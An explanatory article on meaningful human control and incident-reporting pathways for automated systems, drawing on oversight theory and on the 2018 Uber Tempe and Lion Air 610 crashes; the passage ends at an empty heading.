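# Meaningful human control and user reporting for AI in safety-critical workplaces

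## What meaningful human control and a reporting pathway consist of

Meaningful human control means that a person has the information, ability, authority and time to change what an automated system does, and can fairly be held responsible for the outcome. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, but the problem arises every day in hospitals, vehicles, cockpits and security checkpoints, where employers rely on people to catch the mistakes of AI and other automated systems. These people can usually correct only the case in front of them. To get the underlying fault fixed, they need a reporting pathway that takes a user's report through sorting and human review to a correction and a reply to the person who reported it.

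In a hypothetical case, a radiologist on a night shift reads head CT scans with an AI tool that marks suspected brain haemorrhages and moves the marked scans up her list. The tool leaves one scan unmarked, but the patient fell the day before and has become drowsy, so the radiologist still goes through the images slice by slice. She finds a thin layer of blood that the tool missed, reports a haemorrhage and phones the neurosurgeons.

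That example illustrates most of the subject's terms. The tool is *clinical decision support*, software that gives health workers alerts, scores or recommendations about a patient. European law calls the company that developed the tool and put it on the market the *provider*, and the hospital that uses it the *deployer*. The hospital has assigned the radiologist to monitor the tool and step in when it errs. This work is *human oversight*, and she is the *overseer* as well as the user. When she reported a bleed where the tool had found none, she made an *override*, a user's decision to disregard, replace or reverse an AI system's output in a particular case. If she had trusted the unmarked scan despite the visible blood, she would have shown *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

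The patient is now being cared for, but the tool is unchanged and may well miss the next thin bleed too, perhaps when a more tired colleague is on duty. So the radiologist flags the case before going home. A safety officer then performs *triage*, sorting the night's reports by urgency and type and deciding who should look at each one. A senior radiologist with the power to restrict the tool examines the scan. This step is *human review*, the examination of a flagged output or decision by a person who can change it. If the hospital wants to know how often its staff would catch such a miss, it can use a *planted error*, adding an old scan with a known bleed to the list, unmarked, to check whether they notice the bleed.

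### Approving, watching and reviewing

Specialists distinguish three human roles by when a person is involved in an automated process. A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, a human on the loop watches the system run and can veto its actions, and a human after the loop reviews what it did. These terms don't specify how much the person can change.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure that, based on computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can calculate. It models the whole arrangement as an "oracle machine", a program that pauses at certain points, sends a question to an outside source (here, the person) and continues with the answer. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. A stop button does not count, since pressing it produces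 no output.

An arrangement is "trivial monitoring" if it has no real queries, so the person cannot affect what the machine computes and can only let the result through or halt it. It is "endpoint action" if there is exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer becomes the output. "Involved interaction" has more than one real query, possibly with no fixed limit on their number. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the three with a car's route planner, which can show the driver a single route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or ask questions throughout the planning about details such as the departure time and the number of stops.

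By this measure, live monitoring with a veto is trivial monitoring, and so is much prior approval. An official who can only sign or refuse to sign has the same influence as someone with a stop button, even though she decides before the action and may appear to have more power. Approval becomes endpoint action when the person may substitute a different answer, as the radiologist did. Review afterwards falls outside the scheme because the machine has already finished. If the result is reversible, the reviewer can undo it; otherwise she can influence only later cases.

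A veto is still worth having, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role. But a veto would not have helped the patient with the thin bleed, because stopping a tool that has failed to mark a scan does not reveal the bleed.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because each question gives the person a glimpse of what the machine is doing. Their argument is theoretical, and they set out the drawbacks of such interaction. Long exchanges tire people, and many small inputs can look like serious engagement while barely changing the output. Blame also becomes harder to assign, because it is difficult to find the step that caused the harm in a long chain of human and machine steps. The mathematics also doesn't account for human limits. Twenty yes-or-no questions are formally equivalent to one choice from a list of about a million options, but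 nobody could use such a list. So the formal type of an arrangement limits how much influence a person can have, and the rest of the set-up determines how much of that influence she has in practice. Of the five kinds of failure that Chiodo and colleagues catalogue, only one lies with the person; the others lie in the machine, the workflow, the interface and the outside circumstances.

### Tracking and tracing

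Influence over an output is not enough to settle who can fairly be held responsible for it. Later work keeps returning to the philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which starts from the complaint that being "in the loop" proves little. A soldier who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on is in the loop, and so is one who does not know what the weapon can and cannot do. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) adds the case of systems that work far too fast and at far too large a scale for any supervisor to follow.

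Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of free will by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which a person is responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They adapt this theory to machines as two conditions, both of which a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A haemorrhage tool could go wrong in the same way, say by associating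 blood with the particular scanner that the emergency department uses. It would score well in that hospital, but it would be tracking the scanner instead of the blood that doctors care about, so it could fail on any patient whose scan came from another machine.

*Tracing* means that the outcome leads back to at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system. That person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what its use may cause, and also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Similarly, a drunk driver may be in no state to be responsible at the moment of the crash, but was responsible earlier, when choosing to drink.

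Tracing can fail even when no one means harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. In a hospital, the provider's engineers might know that the tool is weak on thin bleeds but consider diagnosis the doctors' responsibility, while the radiologist accepts that responsibility but hasn't been told about the weakness. Tracing requires someone who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for its use, and neither case has such a person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore give users a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers a duty to make that check possible.

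Neither condition requires a person to operate the system directly. The relevant reasons may be those of a designer or a legislator, and people can gain control by changing the surroundings, for instance by giving automated cars a separate lane so that they never encounter cyclists. A hospital could likewise use the tool only for patients on whom it works well. Some critics of autonomous weapons reject this view and insist on a human decision shortly before each attack. Meaningful control also does not guarantee good conduct. On this account, a commander who knowingly sends an indiscriminate weapon on an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it and is culpable for that reason.

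The account leaves a lot to be decided case by case, above all whose reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to them. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a review, found no consistent set of conditions in the literature, although 17 of the works in its sample named tracing and 12 named tracking. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, make both conditions harder to meet. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), such a system can respond perfectly to the reasons closest to the action but not to more distant ones, such as the purpose behind an instruction.

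### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, although in everyday speech a radiologist who corrects one report and a committee that reviews a month of reports both "oversee" the tool. Control happens before or during operation, as part of engineering and day-to-day running, and aims to prevent failures. A programmed limit on what a machine may do is one example. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, remedy them or give people a reason to prevent the next one. It includes appeals from automated decisions to a human reviewer and the reporting of accidents and near misses. Overseers who want to prevent harm still need some means of control, because a report can prevent harm only if it leads to a change in the tool.

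Whether a person's role counts as control or oversight depends on where one draws the boundaries of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with quality inspection at the end. The inspector's rejections are control if she is part of the system, but oversight after the fact if the system is only the machinery. The radiologist's override can be classified either way too. Manheim and Homewood treat the choice as a management decision that can affect how the organisation runs the system in practice. Whichever label the organisation picks, they want it to state what its people do, which risk this addresses and how it might fail. Control during operation fails when the system runs too fast or the person's attention lapses, while oversight afterwards is of little use if nobody can detect the error or repair the damage.

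Many writers use "oversight" more broadly than this. European law uses the broader sense when it requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems while they are in use. A framework by psychologists, computer scientists and lawyers, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, does too. In this sense, the radiologist's override is also oversight.

### Three layers and five preconditions

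Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) present that framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define human oversight as deliberate human activity intended to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to a sufficient degree. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Because oversight must be deliberate, the organisation has to assign the work and train people for it, and a colleague's chance look at the screen does not count. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

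Oversight in this sense has at least three layers. In the *real-time* layer, the radiologist corrects the tool's output for one patient before it can do damage. In the *systemic* layer, senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers look for patterns across many cases, and can have the tool retrained, redesigned or suspended. In the *compliance* layer, regulators and compliance officers enforce laws and contracts, for example by ordering retraining after reports from patients. The layers are defined by role, so the same person can work in more than one.

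People monitor and intervene within each layer. Gaube and colleagues name three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervention. They treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues that something is wrong until the evidence justifies intervening.

Information must first be *available*. A false alarm puts a mark on the image for the radiologist to judge, but after a miss, the unmarked scan looks the same as one of a healthy brain unless the tool also displays a sound confidence score or a warning that the patient moved in the scanner. She must then *detect* the cue, which may be buried among other alerts or appear when she is worn out. Finally, she must *interpret* it correctly. Automation bias affects this step, because a person can see the contrary evidence and still give it too little weight. In their worked example of automated insulin delivery, Gaube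 and colleagues describe the bias as trusting the system over physical symptoms, as when a patient feels shaky but believes the pump. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) attributes the bias to a general human tendency to passively accept what automated systems supply. How far trained doctors share this tendency is an empirical question.

To intervene, the overseer needs *capability*: permission to act, the skill to do it, a correct picture of the situation, willingness to act and, where several people share the work, coordination with the others. The intervention also needs *feasibility*, meaning it is available and workable at that moment. A radiologist may be allowed to override the tool but lack the time, with forty scans waiting and a turnaround target to meet. Chiodo and colleagues cite an earlier list by Sterz and co-authors,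 in which an effective overseer needs an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on their own judgement, the power to intervene and intentions in line with the goals of oversight. Gaube and colleagues build on that work and treat feasibility separately, so that a shortage of time no longer looks like a weakness of the overseer.

The framework is a design aid, and there is not yet evidence that using it reduces harm. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and radiology, and found that filling it in revealed problems, such as the risk in the hiring case that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. They also warn that an organisation that gives someone responsibility without the means to fulfil it creates an illusion of control and a scapegoat for when something goes wrong.

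### From one override to a repair

When the radiologist overrides the tool, she corrects only that case. Her report goes to the neurosurgeons, and the people in charge of the tool learn nothing from it. She cannot retrain the software herself, and the people who could do not see her patients. In the framework of Gaube and colleagues, an overseer in the real-time layer who detects a risk she cannot remove flags it to the systemic layer and asks for action there.

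Gaube and colleagues list clusters of overrides among the signals that systemic overseers should watch, and staff can search for faults without waiting for complaints. The screening described in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) found, among other things, a prompt about a patient's home medicines that fired if a physician opened the task before the pharmacist had finished. But counting overrides is not enough, because an override alone seldom shows why the user made it. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers several million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. In 37.7% of cases the user chose no reason, and in another 43.3% the reason was the menu entry "physician approved override", which does not explain the decision. Users typed their own entry in fewer than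 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

These were conventional drug alerts, which leave a record when someone dismisses them. When the tool misses a bleed, there is no alert to dismiss, so the hospital has no record that the radiologist overrode the tool unless it has software that compares the tool's output with the final report.

A reporting pathway therefore needs someone to notice and flag the problem, someone to triage the flag, and someone with the power to change things to review it. The review then has to lead to action and a reply to the reporter. Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reconstructed most of this route in *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, using interviews with 25 staff at three Sydney hospitals. They studied electronic medical records rather than AI, focusing on errors that were unlikely or impossible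 with paper charts, such as picking the wrong dose from a drop-down menu.

Mainly nurses and pharmacists had to notice these errors, which was hard because a nurse had to work out from the record what the doctor had meant to prescribe. Kinlay and colleagues cite earlier research at two hospitals that found 493 such errors, of which staff had detected only 13% before the researchers came. Staff who noticed an error either wrote to the clinical informatics team, which looks after the software, or filed a report in the general incident system. The team depended on them because, as one of its pharmacists said, "You don't have anything that can alert you." The team then checked whether the software was at fault and ran reports to see whether the same error was occurring elsewhere. Where possible, they had the design changed, for example by adding a warning when a doctor prescribes a second blood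 thinner. Some faults remained because the system did not allow the change, and some changes introduced new errors.

The hospital would handle the radiologist's flag in much the same way. The safety officer groups it with two similar flags from the previous month. The senior radiologist pulls every scan on which the tool marked nothing but the final report recorded a haemorrhage, and finds that most of the bleeds were thin. The hospital stops relying on the tool to rule out bleeds in patients with head injuries and informs the provider, which can retrain the model. The radiologist who overrode the tool could not have taken any of these steps herself, but they all depended on her flag.

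A reporting pathway can fail at any step. Some of the health care managers interviewed for *Nurse and Other Healthcare Managers' Experiences and Recommendations for Patient Incident Reporting* (2025) admitted that they marked reports as ready without taking any action because they lacked time. A count of closed reports would therefore overstate how many had been acted on.

Hospitals often don't reply to staff who report incidents. Of 16 respondents in *Identifying barriers and benefits of patient safety event reporting toward user-centered design* (2015), ten had received no feedback on the cases they reported or could not remember any. In *Policy implementers' perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines* (2026), a nurse at a South African hospital saw no point in reporting to people who never came back with feedback, and a junior doctor at another hospital had little motivation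 to fill in the forms. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (2025) aims to remove deterrents to reporting, including nurses' doubts about whether anyone uses the reports. The interview studies are small and concern incident reporting in general. They record how staff feel about reporting, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of the number of reports before and after a hospital starts replying.

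The 16 respondents thought a reply should cover whether the manager had received the report, who was reviewing it, how far the review had got, what it found and what had changed. On her next shift, the radiologist can use the last two items to decide how closely to read an unmarked scan.

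## The 2018 Tempe crash: a test driver who was expected to intervene

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take control if the software made a mistake. Like the radiologist, she was an overseer, but she had seconds to act instead of minutes.

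The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign legal fault. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software, both still under development.

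### From detection to impact

The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead and the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
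| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; one-second braking delay begins |
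| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The changes of label did so much harm because the software predicted an object's path from its label and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. Each time, it treated Herzberg as a new object that was standing still or, once a label had lasted a moment, moving with the traffic in the next lane. It could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crosswalk only if it had tracked that person as a pedestrian throughout. Uber later changed both features. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

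When the software finally registered an emergency, a built-in delay that Uber called "action suppression" kept the system from braking for one second. Uber had introduced the delay for fear that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. It gave the system time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but no sound alerted the operator when it began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if braking within a preset limit could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert, slowed gradually and relied on the operator, even though hard braking can make an unavoidable collision less severe.

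### The safeguards that Uber removed

The Volvo came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Both were off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that their radars used the same frequencies and might interfere, and that the brake module could not prioritize competing commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Those results come from the manufacturer and assume ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, tested a real car with a motorised dummy, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed down considerably. Before resuming testing in December 2018, Uber resolved the technical conflict by changing its radars' frequency and agreeing with Volvo on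 which system would take priority.

Uber had also reduced the number of operators in the car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator watched the road while a second noted unusual events on a laptop in the passenger seat. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking easier, and gave both jobs to the driver. It described the change as an operational decision that let it increase the number of test vehicles. The remaining operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might spot a hazard or object to phone use.

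### The operator and her supervisors

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. A camera inside the car recorded her gaze. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes or so she looked down 23 times. The final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data show no interaction at that point.

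The test driver had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode. The NTSB attributed her distraction to *automation complacency*, which is poor monitoring of an automated system, typically because it seldom fails. Research has found this effect in settings including air traffic control and industrial monitoring, and it implies that people supervise a system less well as it becomes more reliable. Complacency differs from automation bias, in which a person sees contrary evidence but discounts it, because a complacent person may never see the evidence.

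Uber rarely watched the video from the inward-facing cameras, which would have shown how its operators behaved. It usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Even with so few checks, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. The penalty was dismissal, but Uber dismissed only nine of them and retrained the rest. Vasquez had a clean disciplinary record and had received an award for her performance in late 2017. The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager.

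### The warning five days earlier

An Uber manager had complained about much of this before the crash. On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, who worked in the testing-operations group, emailed Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, and six other executives and lawyers. The Information, a technology news outlet, made the email public that December. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that the outlet had verified Miller's claims with current and former Uber employees.

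Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of poor behaviour by the operator or the technology. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quoted him as saying that a car was damaged "nearly every other day in February". Smart Cities Dive reported that the cars hit something every 15,000 miles and that operators had to take control every one to three miles. It also reported that Uber had not promptly investigated several accidents, including one in which a car drove along the sidewalk. Miller also criticised the training and vetting of operators, and he proposed putting a second person back in each car, as Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reported.

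Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with those Uber gave investigators. The company's records list 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. Damage every other day would mean about 14 cases in February alone. Miller may also have been counting minor damage and accidents during manual driving, which would explain the gap, but the two sets of figures do not establish how often the software was at fault.

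Little is known about how the executives responded. Uber was still testing with one operator per car five days later, and Miller left the company that month. Five days is a short time to investigate such a list of complaints, although Uber was able to suspend all its road tests the day after the crash. In December 2018, Uber brought back the second operator and added a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. It also introduced "concern reporting", which lets any employee report a safety problem and request a halt to testing. Miller's warning reached people who could change things, so the weak point was in reviewing the warning and acting on it.

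### Which conditions failed

Among the preconditions that Gaube and colleagues list for monitoring and intervention, detection most clearly failed. Herzberg was visible. A few nights later, a police officer drove the same car slowly towards a colleague with a bicycle and could see the colleague from 637 feet away. But the tablet showed only the route and the car's movement, so even an attentive operator would not have known that the software could not reliably classify something ahead.

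Vasquez also had the capability to intervene. She had trained for the job and could take over at any moment by steering or braking. Whether intervention was feasible depended on where she was looking. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez had about one second left when she looked up.

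That calculation may make the arrangement look somewhat safer than it was. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified something, so a conscientious operator might have spent part of those seconds waiting to see whether the car would brake. An earlier alert would not have solved the problem either, because the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the crash. When the system had sounded an alert about 19 minutes earlier, Vasquez took control after three seconds, which was a reasonable response but would have been far too slow in this emergency.

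Tracking failed outright because the car's behaviour did not respond to the fact that a person was crossing the road. Uber's staff knew that people cross between crosswalks, since the company used motorised dummies to train its operators for this, but the software's predictions made too little allowance for it.

Tracing is harder to judge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person who understands the system and the responsibility that comes with it. Vasquez had learned about the software's limitations and accepted the job of compensating for them, so she meets the condition on a literal reading. The executives who received Miller's email arguably could have met it too. But nobody effectively took responsibility for the whole arrangement. The engineers relied on the operator to brake, her supervisors rarely checked whether she was watching, and the head of operations was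 also the safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The condition seems too weak because one person can satisfy it even when a system's safety depends on many people.

### Who took the blame

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. As contributing factors, it listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors consultant Marc Green finds this inconsistent, because the investigators first stress that such an operator will inevitably lose vigilance and then name her as the cause.

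Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023). The conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completes probation, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal commentary. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and agreed in 2020 to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, a competitor.

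In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this pattern after the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest person absorbs the blame for an automated system they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused on operator error and paid less attention to the design of the controls.

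Vasquez had a clear duty and broke it. Uber's rules banned phones, Arizona law forbids drivers to watch television at the wheel, and she had full use of the brakes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Her conduct makes Tempe a less clear-cut example of Elish's complaint than a crash in which the operator did everything possible. But it does little to excuse Uber, which knew that operators were using phones, seldom checked, and had made one person's attention the last safeguard after removing others. Elish's complaint can hold even if Vasquez was guilty, because it concerns how much of the blame falls on one person.

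### Remote assistance in 2026

Driverless services have since removed the person from the car but kept some staff who assist remotely. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote staff answer specific questions from the driving software and do not watch vehicles continuously. The software can use or reject their answers. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 of these agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped vehicle.

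Remote assistance avoids asking anyone to watch a road for hours while nothing happens, but people become involved only when the software detects that it needs help. Uber's software in Tempe did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so remote assistance would have been useless.

A human answer can also make things worse. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the NTSB's preliminary account, describes the incident, and the cause is still under investigation. In the terms of Chiodo and colleagues, this was a real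 query because the agent's answer changed what the car did, in this case leading it to break the law. The local school district had been reporting similar incidents since the start of the school year, and a month before this one Waymo had notified regulators of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven companies for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven said their software would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but the Austin incident puts that in doubt. None would disclose how often remote staff step in. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph, while most of the other companies say theirs only advise. No federal standards govern the work, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much these services depend on it.

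Aurora, which took over Uber's self-driving unit, now runs driverless trucks. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, the company's reply to the senator, Interiano (2026) writes that remote staff work 12-hour shifts answering the trucks' requests and cannot drive the trucks. Employees can send safety concerns to the safety department, which triages each report and tracks it until it is resolved, and the company forbids retaliation for reporting. The reply gives no figures for how many reports have led to a change.

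## Lion Air 610 and confidential reporting in aviation

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. A program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed down the nose of the aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX. MCAS followed fixed rules and was not a learning system, but the pilots faced two problems that users of AI also face. They had to override a machine that was acting on false information, and they had to describe the fault well enough for someone else to repair it. The night before, another crew had managed to override MCAS on the same aircraft but had not described the fault well enough for it to be repaired.

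The fullest account is KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport accident investigators.

### How MCAS worked

Boeing added MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling when a pilot flies by hand with the nose high. A vane on each side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one vane on any given flight. If that vane's reading was too high while the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were retracted, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

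Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the reading was still high. To stop it permanently, they had to disconnect the stabilizer's motor with the cutout switches next to the thrust levers, then adjust the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand. Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts automatic nose-down movement on a 737, but it did not do so while MCAS was active.

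During development, Boeing increased the maximum stabilizer movement per MCAS activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, so two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the nose-down limit. As in Tempe, the design relied on a person as the last safeguard, and Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it promptly. Here, though, neither the manuals nor the training mentioned MCAS, because Boeing had reasoned that it worked in the background and that existing procedures covered its failure.

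### The flight of 28 October

The captain's speed and altitude displays had been failing intermittently for two days when an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. The new sensor read 21 degrees too high, possibly because a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it. The installation test should have revealed the error. The engineer told investigators that the sensor had passed, but there was no record of the test values. The photographs offered as proof showed a different aircraft.

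As the aircraft took off for Jakarta that evening, the captain's control column began to shake. The shaking, which warns of a stall, in which the wings lose lift, continued for about 96 minutes until landing. The two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. The captain handed control to the first officer, checked his own instruments against the standby set and found that his were wrong. The engineer had already briefed him about the new sensor.

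After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat warned that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain noticed that the stabilizer moved by itself whenever the first officer stopped correcting it. He treated this as a "runaway stabilizer", a failure for which pilots memorise a procedure, and used the cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's motor. According to KNKT, this took the crew about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, during which MCAS activated 12 times. When the captain later reconnected the motor, the nose-down movement returned almost at once, so he disconnected the motor again and the crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight.

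He chose to continue to Jakarta because he could control the aircraft and none of the three checklists he had used called for landing at the nearest suitable airport. Boeing had records of 30 flights with a stall warning between 2001 and 2018, and only five of them, including this one, continued to their destination.

### What the captain reported

After landing at 22:56, the captain spoke to an engineer and wrote an entry in the aircraft's maintenance log. He also filed a safety report through the airline's online system and sent the same text to the manager on duty.

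| What happened in flight | Maintenance log | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and altitude displays disagreed | Included | Included |
| Warning light for the control column's artificial feel | Included | Left out |
| Captain's instruments were unreliable | Left out | Included |
| Stabilizer moved by itself | Left out | Included, as the speed trim system "running to the wrong direction" |
| Stall warning throughout the flight | Left out | Left out |
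| Crew used the cutout switches and adjusted the stabilizer by hand | Left out | Left out |

The captain left out the stall warning because he thought it was a result of the faults he had already listed. The crew had also returned the cutout switches to normal after landing, which removed a physical clue.

The 737 MAX was also supposed to display a message when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which about 20% of airlines had chosen but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020. KNKT concluded that the crew would most likely have logged the message, and that the repair procedure for it would have exposed the faulty sensor. Unlike the operator in Tempe, who was looking away from a visible hazard, these pilots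 were watching closely but had no display that identified the fault.

The engineer in Jakarta worked from the log. He flushed the left-hand air-pressure equipment, cleaned an electrical connector, ran tests that the aircraft passed, and released the aircraft at 02:30. He omitted a required leak test, but completing the procedure would not have revealed the fault, because its only check of the angle-of-attack sensors was visual.

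The safety report mentioned the stabilizer's movement, which was the better clue, but it went to different people. The duty manager, who was in Saudi Arabia, thought it described an everyday fault and did not ask for details. The safety department acknowledged it at about 08:30, two hours after the crash.

### The crash the next morning

Flight 610 took off at 06:20 with a new crew and the same faults. Its captain repeatedly countered MCAS with the switches on his control wheel and kept the aircraft at around 5,000 feet. The crew retracted the flaps, extended them again and retracted them for the last time about five minutes into the flight. The flight recorder shows at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 manual corrections between then and the crash. Meanwhile, the first officer struggled to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The instruction to use the cutout switches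 was in another checklist, and the problem did not look like a typical runaway stabilizer because the stabilizer kept stopping.

The captain then handed over control without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer's corrections were too small, and about a minute later he was pulling with around 100 pounds of force as the aircraft dived into the sea.

A fuller log entry might have prevented this, though it would probably have helped the engineer more than the crew. The voice recorder captured the pilots' preparations but no discussion of the previous flight's faults, not even those in the log. Poor reporting was only one of many failures. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarises the investigators' findings and lists nine contributing factors, with Boeing as the catalyst.

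Knowing about the cutout switches was not always enough either. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false angle-of-attack reading. According to preliminary findings that KNKT cites, the crew used the switches but then found that adjusting the stabilizer by hand did not work. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, acts once per false reading and never moves the stabilizer further than a pilot can counter with the control column.

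### What a fault form must ask for

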